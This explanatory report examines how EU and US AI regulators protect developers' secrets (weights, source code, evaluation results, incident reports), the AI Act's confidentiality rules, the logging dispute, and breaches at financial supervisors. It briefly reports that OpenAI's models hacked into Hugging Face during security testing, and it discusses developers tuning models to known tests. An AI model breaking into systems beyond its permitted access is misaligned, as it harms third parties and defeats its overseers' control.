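# Cybersecurity of information held by AI regulators

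## What AI regulators collect and what a breach would expose

AI regulators are public authorities that check whether the companies developing or selling artificial intelligence obey the law. To do this, they collect information that the companies otherwise keep secret, and an intruder who gets into a regulator's computers may be able to steal whatever it stores there. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information to the makers of such models. These models can do many different tasks, and they include the large language models behind chatbots. The office had gained its enforcement powers three weeks earlier under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,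 the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the makers of the most advanced models, which may pose risks of large-scale harm, had to answer additional questions.

Some of those questions concerned the companies' own security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers protect their models, physically and against hacking, from theft by people or AI systems (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, under threat of a fine. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that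 the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. As the answers arrive, the Commission is collecting descriptions of how leading AI companies protect their models.

The office was already receiving information from developers before August. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it had done so since the previous year, through what officials call technical compliance dialogues. Companies also volunteer material. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office wrote to both companies because it found the documents they had already provided insufficient.

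Other authorities hold such material too. In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the products built on them, national market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Elsewhere the enforcer may be a prosecutor. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly unsafe testing. Government offices can obtain internal company documents through such lawsuits, just as regulators can by requesting them.

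### The kinds of material

Technical documentation is the written record of how a company designed, trained and tested a model. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it covers the model's architecture and size, the training and testing process, and evaluation results, and the developer must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Another law firm, Orrick (2024), notes that the Commission may also ask for any other information it needs to judge compliance.

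To examine a model more closely, the Commission can demand access to the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand source code, the program text of the company's software, and model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The demand may also cover the computers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Regulators may also collect training data, which is the text, images and other examples from which a model learned. Developers must publish a summary of this data, but an authority checking a copyright or privacy complaint may need to see the underlying records.

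Incident reports describe what happened when a system failed. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for programmers, during security testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of that incident. Audit evidence, the broadest category, consists of the logs, test results, internal reports and interview notes that an assessment is based on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They mean private auditors, but they expect regulators to receive full, unredacted audit reports in some cases.

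The table adds two kinds of document that are easy to overlook: the companies' descriptions of their own defences and the regulator's working papers. The last column gives estimates based on how quickly each kind of material goes out of date.

| Material | What it contains | Who would want it | Harm if stolen | How long the secret keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Architecture, size, training and testing methods | Rival developers, foreign states | Rivals save the cost of their own research | Months to about two years, until others find the same methods |
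| Source code | Programs that train, run and guard the model | Rivals, intruders looking for flaws | Copying; break-ins through flaws in the code | Months for methods; as long as a flaw stays unrepaired |
| Training data | Examples the model learned from, sometimes including personal data | Rivals, fraudsters | Loss of costly data; exposure of the people in it | Years; for some personal data, a lifetime |
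| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | Rivals, states, criminals | The thief runs the model and can strip out its safeguards | Until freely available models are as good; nobody can recall a copy |
| Evaluation results | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards, with the failures | People who want to misuse the model | A guide to getting past the safeguards | Until the developer fixes the weakness, longer if later models share it |
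| Incident reports | What went wrong, which defences failed, who suffered | Intruders, rivals | Repeat attacks; harm to the organisations affected | Until repairs are complete; longer for reputations |
| Accounts of a firm's defences | How the company protects its models, networks and buildings | Anyone planning a break-in | A plan of the obstacles and the gaps | Often years, because companies rebuild networks slowly |
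| Audit evidence | Logs, internal reports, interview notes | Rivals, intruders, people hunting for a source | A mixture of the above; exposure of staff who spoke openly | Weeks for some logs, years for interviews |
| The regulator's working papers | Planned questions and tests, draft findings | Companies under investigation | Companies prepare for the test in advance | Until the case closes, longer if the regulator reuses its methods |

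### What each loss would do

A breach can cause commercial loss even if no model weights are stolen. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, sued its competitor Mercor in 2025, alleging that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, the executive's new employer. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) lists strategies about a large customer among the documents allegedly taken. Scale AI considered a hundred or so ordinary business documents worth suing over, and a regulator's file on a single developer could easily contain more.

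Exposure of personal data harms people who have no part in the dispute between company and regulator, including the developer's employees and people who appear in training data or incident reports. The AI Office has opened a channel through which employees can report violations by their own companies. The theft of a single message and its sender's name could end that employee's career, and compensating the developer would not repair the harm.

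A record of a security weakness is most useful to attackers soon after the flaw is discovered, and of little use once engineers have repaired it. Its usefulness also depends on what the company has already made public. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026. According to *OpenAI* (Otto, 2026), an article for the news site CyberScoop, the company attributed the breach to failures of both security and alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what its makers intend). A thief who stole a regulator's file on that incident would gain only the details that OpenAI had left out. Companies' answers to the AI Office's security questions are less likely to be public already, since companies have little reason to publish a full account of how they prevent theft.

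Regulators also hold sensitive information of their own, including their test plans. A developer that knew which tests an authority planned to run could prepare its model for them and pass without making it any safer. The European Commission evidently takes this risk seriously, because under its implementing regulation it may require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do with the model. Unlike the other leaks, this kind would harm the public, on whose behalf the regulator tests, and might benefit the developer, so a security plan based only on companies' complaints would miss it.

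### Confidentiality and cybersecurity

Article 78 of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires authorities to keep information confidential and to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" that prevent others from taking it. Authorities must also request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it once they no longer need it.

An AI regulator's staff can keep every promise of confidentiality and still lose a developer's secrets to an intruder. In a hypothetical case, an inspector at a national authority receives a developer's test results. She discusses them only with the case team, refuses to give them to a journalist, and redacts the sensitive passages before a rival's lawyers see the file. But the originals are on a server with a known flaw, and the authority's IT department has not installed the fix its maker released two months ago. An intruder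 uses the flaw to copy the whole folder.

An authority can meet a duty of confidentiality largely through rules and staff discipline, but preventing theft takes engineers, money and constant maintenance, and depends partly on suppliers the authority does not control. The Commission's promise to treat whistleblowers' information confidentially therefore covers what officials will do with a name, but not whether an intruder could read it. A company or an employee deciding what to hand over needs to know both.

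### Custody and firm-controlled access

How much an intruder could take depends first on whether the regulator has a copy of the material. Custody means the regulator holds the material on its own systems. Under firm-controlled access, its staff inspect the material on the company's systems or premises and take no copy away. Brundage and colleagues give an example of such access from other industries, in which a few members of an audit team view certain information on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

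Keeping its own copy of evidence helps an authority that must prove its case later, because the company cannot alter or withdraw that copy. But a developer may spend heavily on protecting a document, and a thief can still steal the authority's copy if it is less well defended. Further copies tend to follow. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and a company facing a fine can have its external lawyers and technical advisers read the unredacted file, either electronically or at the Commission's premises.

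Under the EU's procedure, companies normally send documents to the Commission digitally, which puts the documents in its custody. For access to a model, the Commission specifies the technical means and conditions case by case. The rule doesn't require it to take custody of the weights, so evaluators could work on the developer's machines.

Firm-controlled access also has risks. Inspectors still write notes, which may contain the most sensitive findings. They also need accounts on the company's systems, and an intruder could hijack those accounts. The company's logs would ordinarily be one of the best ways to detect this, but if the Commission has had logging switched off to keep its tests secret, somebody else has to watch for misuse.

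The exposure grows the longer a regulator keeps its files. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after an infringement ends. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years, excluding time spent in court. These limits apply to fines, not to how long officials must keep files, but officials have good reason to keep evidence while a fine is still possible. An interviewee's name will still be sensitive at the end of that time, though design secrets may be out of date long before then.

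### Many firms in one place

Holding many developers' files in one place makes a regulator a more attractive target. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking into an authority costs an attacker €5 million and that each developer's file is worth €1 million to them. No single file would justify the attempt, but 30 files together would return six times the cost. The files may also be worth more together because an attacker can compare them. If every developer has answered the same questions about its defences, the answers show which company is the easiest to rob. An authority therefore has to match its defences to the value of the whole collection.

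A similar breach hit a private company in 2026. Mercor, the defendant in Scale AI's lawsuit, supplied training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Hackers reached it by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many developers use to connect their programs to AI services. An attack through a trusted tool like this is called a supply-chain compromise. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed the breach and that an extortion gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code. Reports that the thieves had obtained customers' datasets and details of customers' secret projects remained unconfirmed. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic began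 investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. The breach thus put both commercial secrets and personal data at risk. A developer under investigation could not respond to a breach at its regulator by withholding material, as Meta could with Mercor.

### The evidence available

No large theft of AI developers' files from a regulator appears to have become public by early December 2026, but other government systems have been breached. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that thieves took names and email addresses from a Commission training website in an attack that staff first detected on 22 October. A month later the Commission was still investigating the scale of the leak, and no AI developers' files had been reported stolen. SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen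 in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that an intrusion into Canadian government networks affected about 125,000 documents. The lack of a known case at an AI regulator is weak reassurance, because the AI Office has had its formal powers for only four months and a theft may go unnoticed if the thief copies files and leaves the originals in place.

Much of the argument about what protection AI regulators need relies on analogy. Legal texts establish what a regulator may demand and what protection it owes, but not whether that protection works. Breaches at financial supervisors and other agencies are real failures, but the public learns only of those that were detected and disclosed, and the stolen files concerned other industries. Government auditors find weaknesses before an attacker does, but they can't tell whether an attacker would have used them. Threat analysts have to use what attackers have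 taken elsewhere to infer what they will want from an AI regulator. The working habits of bank examiners and AI evaluators show which arrangements are workable in practice, and a technical experiment can show that an inspection method works, but only on the system tested. This reasoning is most likely to fail in the comparison itself, because a bank examiner's correspondence may attract quite different attackers from a file of unfixed model weaknesses.

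## What the law requires of authorities that hold AI developers' secrets

The AI Act sets out in detail what authorities may collect from AI developers, but it covers the security of that information in two short clauses. Article 78 requires every authority that applies the Act to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and Article 70 requires national authorities to have "an adequate level of cybersecurity". Neither defines "adequate", and the Act doesn't specify whether an authority must encrypt developers' documents or how quickly it must install security fixes. Other laws fill some of the gap, and which ones apply depends on whether the authority belongs to the EU or to a member state.

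### The duty to protect and delete

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (which certify products before sale) and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, along with inspections and audits, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The protection of trade secrets does not apply where the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets permits disclosure, for instance by a whistleblower who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

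Article 78's rules on data minimisation leave much to the authority's judgement. An authority may request only data that is "strictly necessary", but it is the first to decide what that includes. It must delete the data "as soon as it is no longer needed", subject to other EU and national law, so rules on archives or court evidence may require it to keep a file for longer. The article sets no deadline for deletion and does not require the authority to confirm to the developer that it has deleted the data.

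"Adequate and effective" presumably means that the measures must suit the sensitivity of the data and work in practice. On that reading, an authority must protect model weights far more strongly than a list of contact names, and a defence that was adequate in 2025 may become inadequate as attackers' tools improve. No court appears to have ruled on the phrase. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists concrete measures for developers, but the Act provides for no such code for authorities.

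When authorities share information, more copies need protection. The Commission and member states may pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality. Article 78 doesn't require those agreements to cover the recipient's cybersecurity.

The article specifies where documents must stay in only one situation. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk AI systems for biometrics, policing or border control, they must keep the technical documentation on their own premises. High-risk systems are those to which the Act applies its strictest rules short of a ban. This arrangement resembles firm-controlled access, except that the market surveillance authority can obtain a copy on request. Only its staff with the appropriate security clearance may read the documents or a copy. Private developers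 have no equivalent rule, although a file on the weaknesses of a leading general-purpose model could do as much damage in the wrong hands.

### When the duties began

Article 78 took effect on 2 August 2025. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, gives this date in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) gives the same one. Websites that reproduce the Act disagree about the date, and the heading above Article 78 on artificialintelligenceact.eu wrongly gives 2 August 2026.

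The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed several other dates and left this one alone. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The dates that matter for the security of regulators' files are now these:

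| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 70 and 78: authorities' duties of security and confidentiality | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 74, 91 and 92: powers to obtain documents, data and access to models | 2 August 2026 |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755: procedure for evaluating general-purpose models | 10 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
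| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Authorities' duty to protect the information they held therefore began a year before they gained these powers to demand more. Not all of them could use that year to prepare, because some had not yet been set up. The Omnibus's preamble cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

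### What national authorities may collect

Member states must give their authorities enough money, staff and infrastructure to do their work. According to *Article 70* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the permanent staff must include people with an in-depth understanding of cybersecurity, AI and data protection. Every two years, each state must report to the Commission on its authorities' finances and staffing, but the article doesn't require it to report on how well the authorities protect their systems. An authority with plenty of cybersecurity experts could therefore look well prepared in these reports even if it hadn't fixed known security flaws.

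The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities "full access" to the documentation of high-risk AI systems and to the data sets used to train and test them, as far as the authorities' tasks require it. Where appropriate, and "subject to security safeguards", authorities can get this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through other remote tools. An official could search training records on the developer's server without taking custody of them. The article doesn't require remote access or define the safeguards.

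Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must explain its request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's own documents, or found them insufficient. Because the high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, national authorities will have little ground under this article to demand source code before then. The conditions mainly protect trade secrets, but they also improve security by reducing the amount of source code that could be stolen from authorities.

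Many of these authorities already have other jobs. The market surveillance authority is normally the country's financial supervisor for AI that banks use in their financial services, and usually a data protection authority for AI in policing and border control. AI developers' material may therefore end up on the same networks as bank inspection reports, where an intruder looking for the reports could also find it.

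Authorities may also share the information with other bodies. They report each year to competition regulators on anything that may interest those regulators, and authorities that supervise certain banks should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank. The Omnibus also widened access for public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. These bodies can now obtain documents in machine-readable form from the market surveillance authority if their work requires them, and the authority must request missing documents from the developer where necessary. An authority could therefore acquire sensitive material that it never needed for its own investigations.

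### What the Commission may demand

With general-purpose models, the Commission usually starts by requesting documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons. Each request must state its purpose and specify the information required. A clear purpose also helps security, because it lets a developer argue that a question goes beyond what is strictly necessary and helps officials decide when they no longer need the answer and must delete it.

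Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission go beyond documents and evaluate the model itself. It can do so to check compliance when the documents prove insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. When investigating systemic risks, the Commission doesn't have to show that it tried documents first. It can also request source code without meeting the conditions that bind national authorities. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, which could make a more intrusive request unnecessary. The office would still have to protect its notes about those safeguards.

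The Omnibus gave the AI Office additional powers over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. During an inspection of business premises in the EU, officials may copy data and other records in any form. They may also order a company to retain any documents they consider necessary for assessing compliance. A retention order lets the AI Office preserve evidence without taking custody of it, because the records stay on the company's systems and officials consult them there. But a company under suspicion would be keeping the evidence against itself, so the AI Office would need a way to detect later changes.

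### The rules for evaluating models

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how evaluations work in practice. The Commission had consulted on a draft in the spring. CCIA Europe, the European branch of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, criticised the draft. The table compares the main requests that bear on confidential information in CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) with the final text.

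| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | API access as the preferred method, and any model access only as a last resort | Keeps source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access, as long as the access suits the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging of the Commission's access | No power to switch it off | Keeps the power, within a limit of necessity |
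| The Commission's own security | A strong clause modelled on data protection law | No such clause |
| Outside experts' security | Mandatory measures, with the Commission verifying them | The Commission must assess the experts' security protocols, and experts must commit to maintaining them |
| Experts' copies | Strict deletion when the contract ends | Article 78's general duty to delete, without a fixed date |
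| Objections to an expert | A formal right to object | A right to submit reasoned observations |
| Access to the case file | Need-to-know access and stronger safeguards | A limited number of named outside advisers may see unredacted documents |
| Objections to disclosure | Extensions of the one-week period | One week, with no provision for extending it |
| Live data connections | Deletion of the clause, or consultation with the developer | The Commission may invite the developer's proposals but doesn't have to |
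| Reply to preliminary findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |

The industry group CCIA Europe gained most on procedure and least on the depth of access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the draft already included source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the final rules keep all three. CCIA Europe had complained that the list seemed open-ended. The final list is open-ended, because access "may include but is not limited to" every level that the developer's employees have.

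Some of the limits that CCIA Europe wanted are already in the AI Act. An implementing regulation can't override the law it implements, so Article 78's rule of strict necessity applies even if the Commission doesn't repeat it, and so does Article 92's requirement that a request for access state its purpose and reasons. Developers can best argue for secure arrangements, such as having evaluators work on the developer's own machines, when the Commission sets the technical conditions for each evaluation.

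Article 2 could make those arguments harder, because it requires developers to ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Many security measures are constraints, such as allowing access to weights only from a particular room, blocking internet connections or limiting the amount of data that anyone can copy. Evaluators could probably work from a single room, but a strict limit on copying might prevent them from collecting results. The regulation provides no method for deciding which measures a developer must relax, so each case will depend on what the Commission considers a material obstacle.

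### The dispute over logging

CCIA Europe also objected strongly to the Commission's power over logs, the automatic records of who connected to a system, when, and what they did. It said the draft let the Commission make a developer "disable and remove" any logging of the Commission's access. The Commission's final regulation mentions only disabling, and only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

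Developers have good reason to want logs. Their computers can't distinguish an evaluator from an intruder who has stolen the evaluator's password. Security staff would normally notice the intruder from the logs, because the intruder connects from an unfamiliar place, works at odd hours or copies files that the evaluator never needed. Logs also help investigators work out what a thief took. Without them, the developer and the Commission might be unable to establish whether anyone had copied the weights out of the system. CCIA Europe argues that switching logs off conflicts with developers' duty under the AI Act to protect their most advanced models, and could also break data protection or financial rules.

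The Commission wants to stop developers from preparing their models for its tests. A full log contains the questions that evaluators put to the model, and even a list of connections might show that they had spent two weeks on the component that blocks requests for help with hacking. Article 78 supports the Commission here, because it lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that confidentiality must protect. CCIA Europe proposes instead to keep logging on and rely on confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments. A commitment alone would be hard to enforce, since the Commission couldn't easily tell whether the developer's engineers had read the log.

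A compromise seems possible, because the two sides care about different parts of the record. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a log of accounts, times and data volumes would expose most attempts to copy them, and such a log wouldn't reveal any test questions. The developer's systems could also send the complete log to a store that only the Commission can open, where the Commission's security staff would monitor it for misuse. The necessity limit in the final text arguably obliges the Commission to accept such an arrangement whenever it protects the tests well enough. But the regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own record while the developer's logging is off. An evaluation could therefore go ahead with nobody recording who used the access, which is a serious weakness when that access can include model weights.

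### Experts, lawyers and the case file

Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model have more specific security duties than anyone else under the regulation. They must commit to keeping sensitive information secret, unaltered and accessible to the Commission. They must also maintain appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment, and the Commission may dismiss them if they don't. Article 78's duties of minimisation, cybersecurity and deletion also apply to them, as does the EU treaty rule on professional secrecy, which continues to bind people after their work ends.

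Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has security protocols or access to someone else's. According to CCIA Europe, the draft only required the Commission to take such protocols into account. The final wording is firmer but still sets no minimum standard for them. CCIA Europe also worried about experts who evaluate several competing developers' models, since one careless evaluator could leak secrets from all of them. Under the final text, the Commission must consider earlier appointments when judging an expert's independence, but experts may still evaluate competitors' models. Prohibiting this might be impractical because so few people can evaluate the most advanced models.

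A developer's lawyers and advisers may also receive confidential documents. Once the Commission has notified a company of its preliminary findings, the company can ask to see the case file, which may include material from competitors, customers or former employees. The company itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A small number of lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can see the rest without redactions, but the Commission must know their names in advance. They may show the documents only to people who have signed the same terms. If they join the company or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, they must report it and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents.

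These rules deal thoroughly with the risk that an adviser will disclose secrets, but they set no security standard for the adviser's computers. A law firm with several technology companies as clients is an attractive target for hackers. The Commission can reduce this risk case by case, since it decides how long access lasts and whether advisers read the documents electronically or at its premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs the accused company's need to see it. Companies can't see the Commission's own correspondence and internal documents, which gives some protection to its test plans.

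Companies that supply documents have to defend their secrets within short deadlines. The Commission may require them to mark confidential passages and justify each claim, and if they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, it tells the company that it intends to disclose the material, and the company has one week to object. After an objection, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. The company could use that time to ask an EU court to intervene. CCIA Europe called the week to object particularly short where many documents are in dispute. Developers can request more time when the Commission sets a deadline, but the regulation itself sets this one, so the extension rule doesn't seem to cover it.

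Officials can't necessarily delete a file when they close the case. The Commission may reopen proceedings if, for example, its original decision rested on misleading information or the model's risks change significantly. CCIA Europe wanted to restrict reopening to significant new evidence, but the final regulation lists possible grounds and sets no time limit, so officials could argue that they still need old files. Article 78 would support deleting material with little further use, such as a complete copy of a data set that evaluators have finished analysing, but the regulation leaves that decision to the officials handling the case.

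Documents sent digitally to the Commission need a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The signature helps the Commission confirm who sent a document and whether anyone has altered it since. If a file contains malware, or the Commission can't verify the signature, the document doesn't count as received. Senders can use registered post or hand delivery when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult.

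These checks protect the Commission's systems from infected files and its cases from forged documents, but they don't keep a thief from reading what the Commission has stored. The Commission may issue technical specifications for transmission, but for storage the regulation doesn't mention encryption, separate networks for sensitive cases or any recognised security standard. CCIA Europe had asked for a clause based on Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lists measures such as encryption and regular testing of defences. Such a clause would still have let the Commission decide what was appropriate in each case, but it would have given developers something more specific to ask about.

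### The security law for EU institutions

The AI Office must follow more specific security rules under Regulation 2023/2841, a general cybersecurity law in force since January 2024. The regulation covers all EU institutions, bodies and agencies, including the Commission, which the AI Office is part of. Each institution had to establish a framework for managing cybersecurity risks by 8 April 2025 and put its protective measures in place by 8 September 2025. It must also assess the maturity of its defences at least every two years.

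The measures include encryption and multi-factor authentication as the norm, so that a stolen password alone doesn't let an intruder in. Institutions must take steps towards "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device afresh, even those already inside it. They must also look for malware and spyware and pay attention to the security of the software they buy. These duties are more useful for protecting AI developers' secrets than the general wording of Article 78, but they apply to an institution's systems as a whole and don't treat a server that holds model weights differently from any other system.

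An interinstitutional board oversees the regulation. It can warn an institution that doesn't comply, request an audit, and recommend that member states and other institutions temporarily stop sending it data, but it can't impose fines. The regulation excludes systems that handle EU classified information, which have stricter rules. A developer's trade secrets don't count as classified just because they are valuable, so the regulation covers the AI Office's ordinary case files unless the Commission decides to classify them.

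EU institutions must report significant incidents to CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. But neither Article 78 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to tell a developer that someone has stolen its file. Data protection law does require EU institutions to inform individuals if a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk, so an engineer named in stolen interview notes may have a clearer right to a warning than the company whose source code was in the same folder. The company needs the warning too, because it may have to repair the flaws that the stolen documents describe before the thief can exploit them.

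Regulation 2023/2841 doesn't cover national authorities. Many of them probably fall under the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires central government bodies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. The directive's effect on a particular regulator depends on national law, so a developer that sends similar documents to authorities in several countries may get a different level of protection in each.

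### California and New York

American states have so far limited the problem mainly by collecting less information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each report gives the incident's date, the reason it qualifies and a brief description. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Unlike the European Commission, the office has no power under the law to demand weights or source code. Someone who stole the reports could still learn about embarrassing failures, but wouldn't get what they needed to run a developer's model.

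Under SB 53, the office must take all necessary precautions to ensure that only staff with a specific need to know can see the summaries on internal use, and to protect the summaries from unauthorised access. On access, this is clearer than Article 78, which binds people to confidentiality without expressly limiting how many colleagues may open a file. A need-to-know rule helps against intruders as well as gossip, since a stolen staff account is less useful if most accounts can't open the summaries. SB 53's clause doesn't expressly extend to incident reports, which may describe how a developer's defences failed. Before passing incident reports on to other parts of government, the office or the state's attorney general must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

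SB 53 also leaves some sensitive material with the developer. When a company publishes its safety framework, it may remove passages to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must keep the complete version for five years. The state can seek the missing passages if it needs them, and until then it has no copy of them to secure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian model and put a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of it. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The department already enforces a detailed cybersecurity regulation on banks and insurers, including rules on encryption and multi-factor authentication. That regulation binds the companies the department licenses and not the department itself, but its staff should know better than most what secure storage involves.

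Public-records laws pose a separate risk because they let anyone, including journalists and competitors, request government documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries on internal use and employees' reports from California's public-records act. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger the security of their computer systems. EU institutions must generally refuse access to documents if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. California's exemption is more predictable for developers because it covers whole categories of reports, while the EU's requires officials to weigh the harm against the public interest.

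An exemption of this kind, like a promise of confidentiality, does not stop anyone from stealing the document. Developers that negotiate hard over exemptions but ignore how the authority stores their documents would be protecting their secrets from competitors' lawyers but not from foreign intelligence services.

### From duty to performance

A developer that suffered a loss could sue the authority. Under the EU treaties, the Union must compensate for damage that its institutions cause, but the claimant has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage and a causal link between them. The breach would be difficult to prove because "adequate" is vague. The causal link might be even harder to prove, because the documents could have been stolen from the developer itself, or from its lawyers or contractors, who may also have copies. If the Commission had ordered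 the developer to turn off its logging, some of the evidence about where the theft happened might never have been recorded.

A reader of the statutes can identify missing safeguards, such as a duty to notify the developer of a theft, but can't judge how well an authority protects its files from day to day. In October 2026, Commission staff detected the theft of names and email addresses from one of the Commission's training websites, 13 months after its deadline for the measures in Regulation 2023/2841. The breach doesn't prove that the Commission had failed to comply, since even well-defended systems are sometimes breached.

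## Breaches at financial supervisors

Financial supervisors have collected companies' secrets for decades. A bank supervisor's files contain unpublished financial figures, examiners' criticisms and the banks' own accounts of weaknesses in their computer systems. The AI Office began asking developers for similar accounts of their defences in August 2026. Between 2015 and 2025, hackers or employees compromised the systems or files of at least eight financial authorities in the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Official statements and court filings describe most of these cases in enough detail to compare them.

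### The OCC's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an independent bureau of the US Treasury, supervises about 1,000 institutions. According to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), the banks it supervises hold about two-thirds of all US bank assets. From 2023 to 2025, an intruder had access to the email of some of the OCC's most senior staff.

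In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said that the intruder used a service account, which belongs to a computer program rather than a person, to get into staff mailboxes on Microsoft's cloud service. The account had administrator's privileges. A contractor ran the agency's email system. The intruder connected through a commercial virtual private network, which hides a user's real location. Mandiant, a security firm that the OCC hired, found no sign that the intruder had taken over other accounts or moved into other OCC systems. The OCC did not explain in the letter how the intruder gained control of the service account.

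Published accounts of the OCC email breach disagree about when it began and how many emails it exposed. Claims Journal (2025) carried what seems to be an early version of a Bloomberg story, in which unnamed people put the breach at more than 150,000 emails from June 2023 onwards. SC Media's *Over 150K Treasury OCC emails compromised in almost two-year breach* also gives June. Murphy and Bleiberg's *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (2025), a fuller version of the Bloomberg story, quotes a draft letter to Congress from the OCC's chief information officer, which puts the start in May 2023 and the total at roughly 150,000 emails. It gives the number of accounts as about 103. SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), a later letter from four financial trade associations, reports approximately 148,000 emails but cites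 Bloomberg for the figure.

The draft letter deserves the most weight, because the OCC wrote it after investigating and the other figures come from press reports. On that basis, the intruder had access for about 21 months, from May 2023 until the OCC disabled the account on 12 February 2025. This is somewhat longer than the "year and a half" in some reports. The OCC's public statements give neither a start date nor a count.

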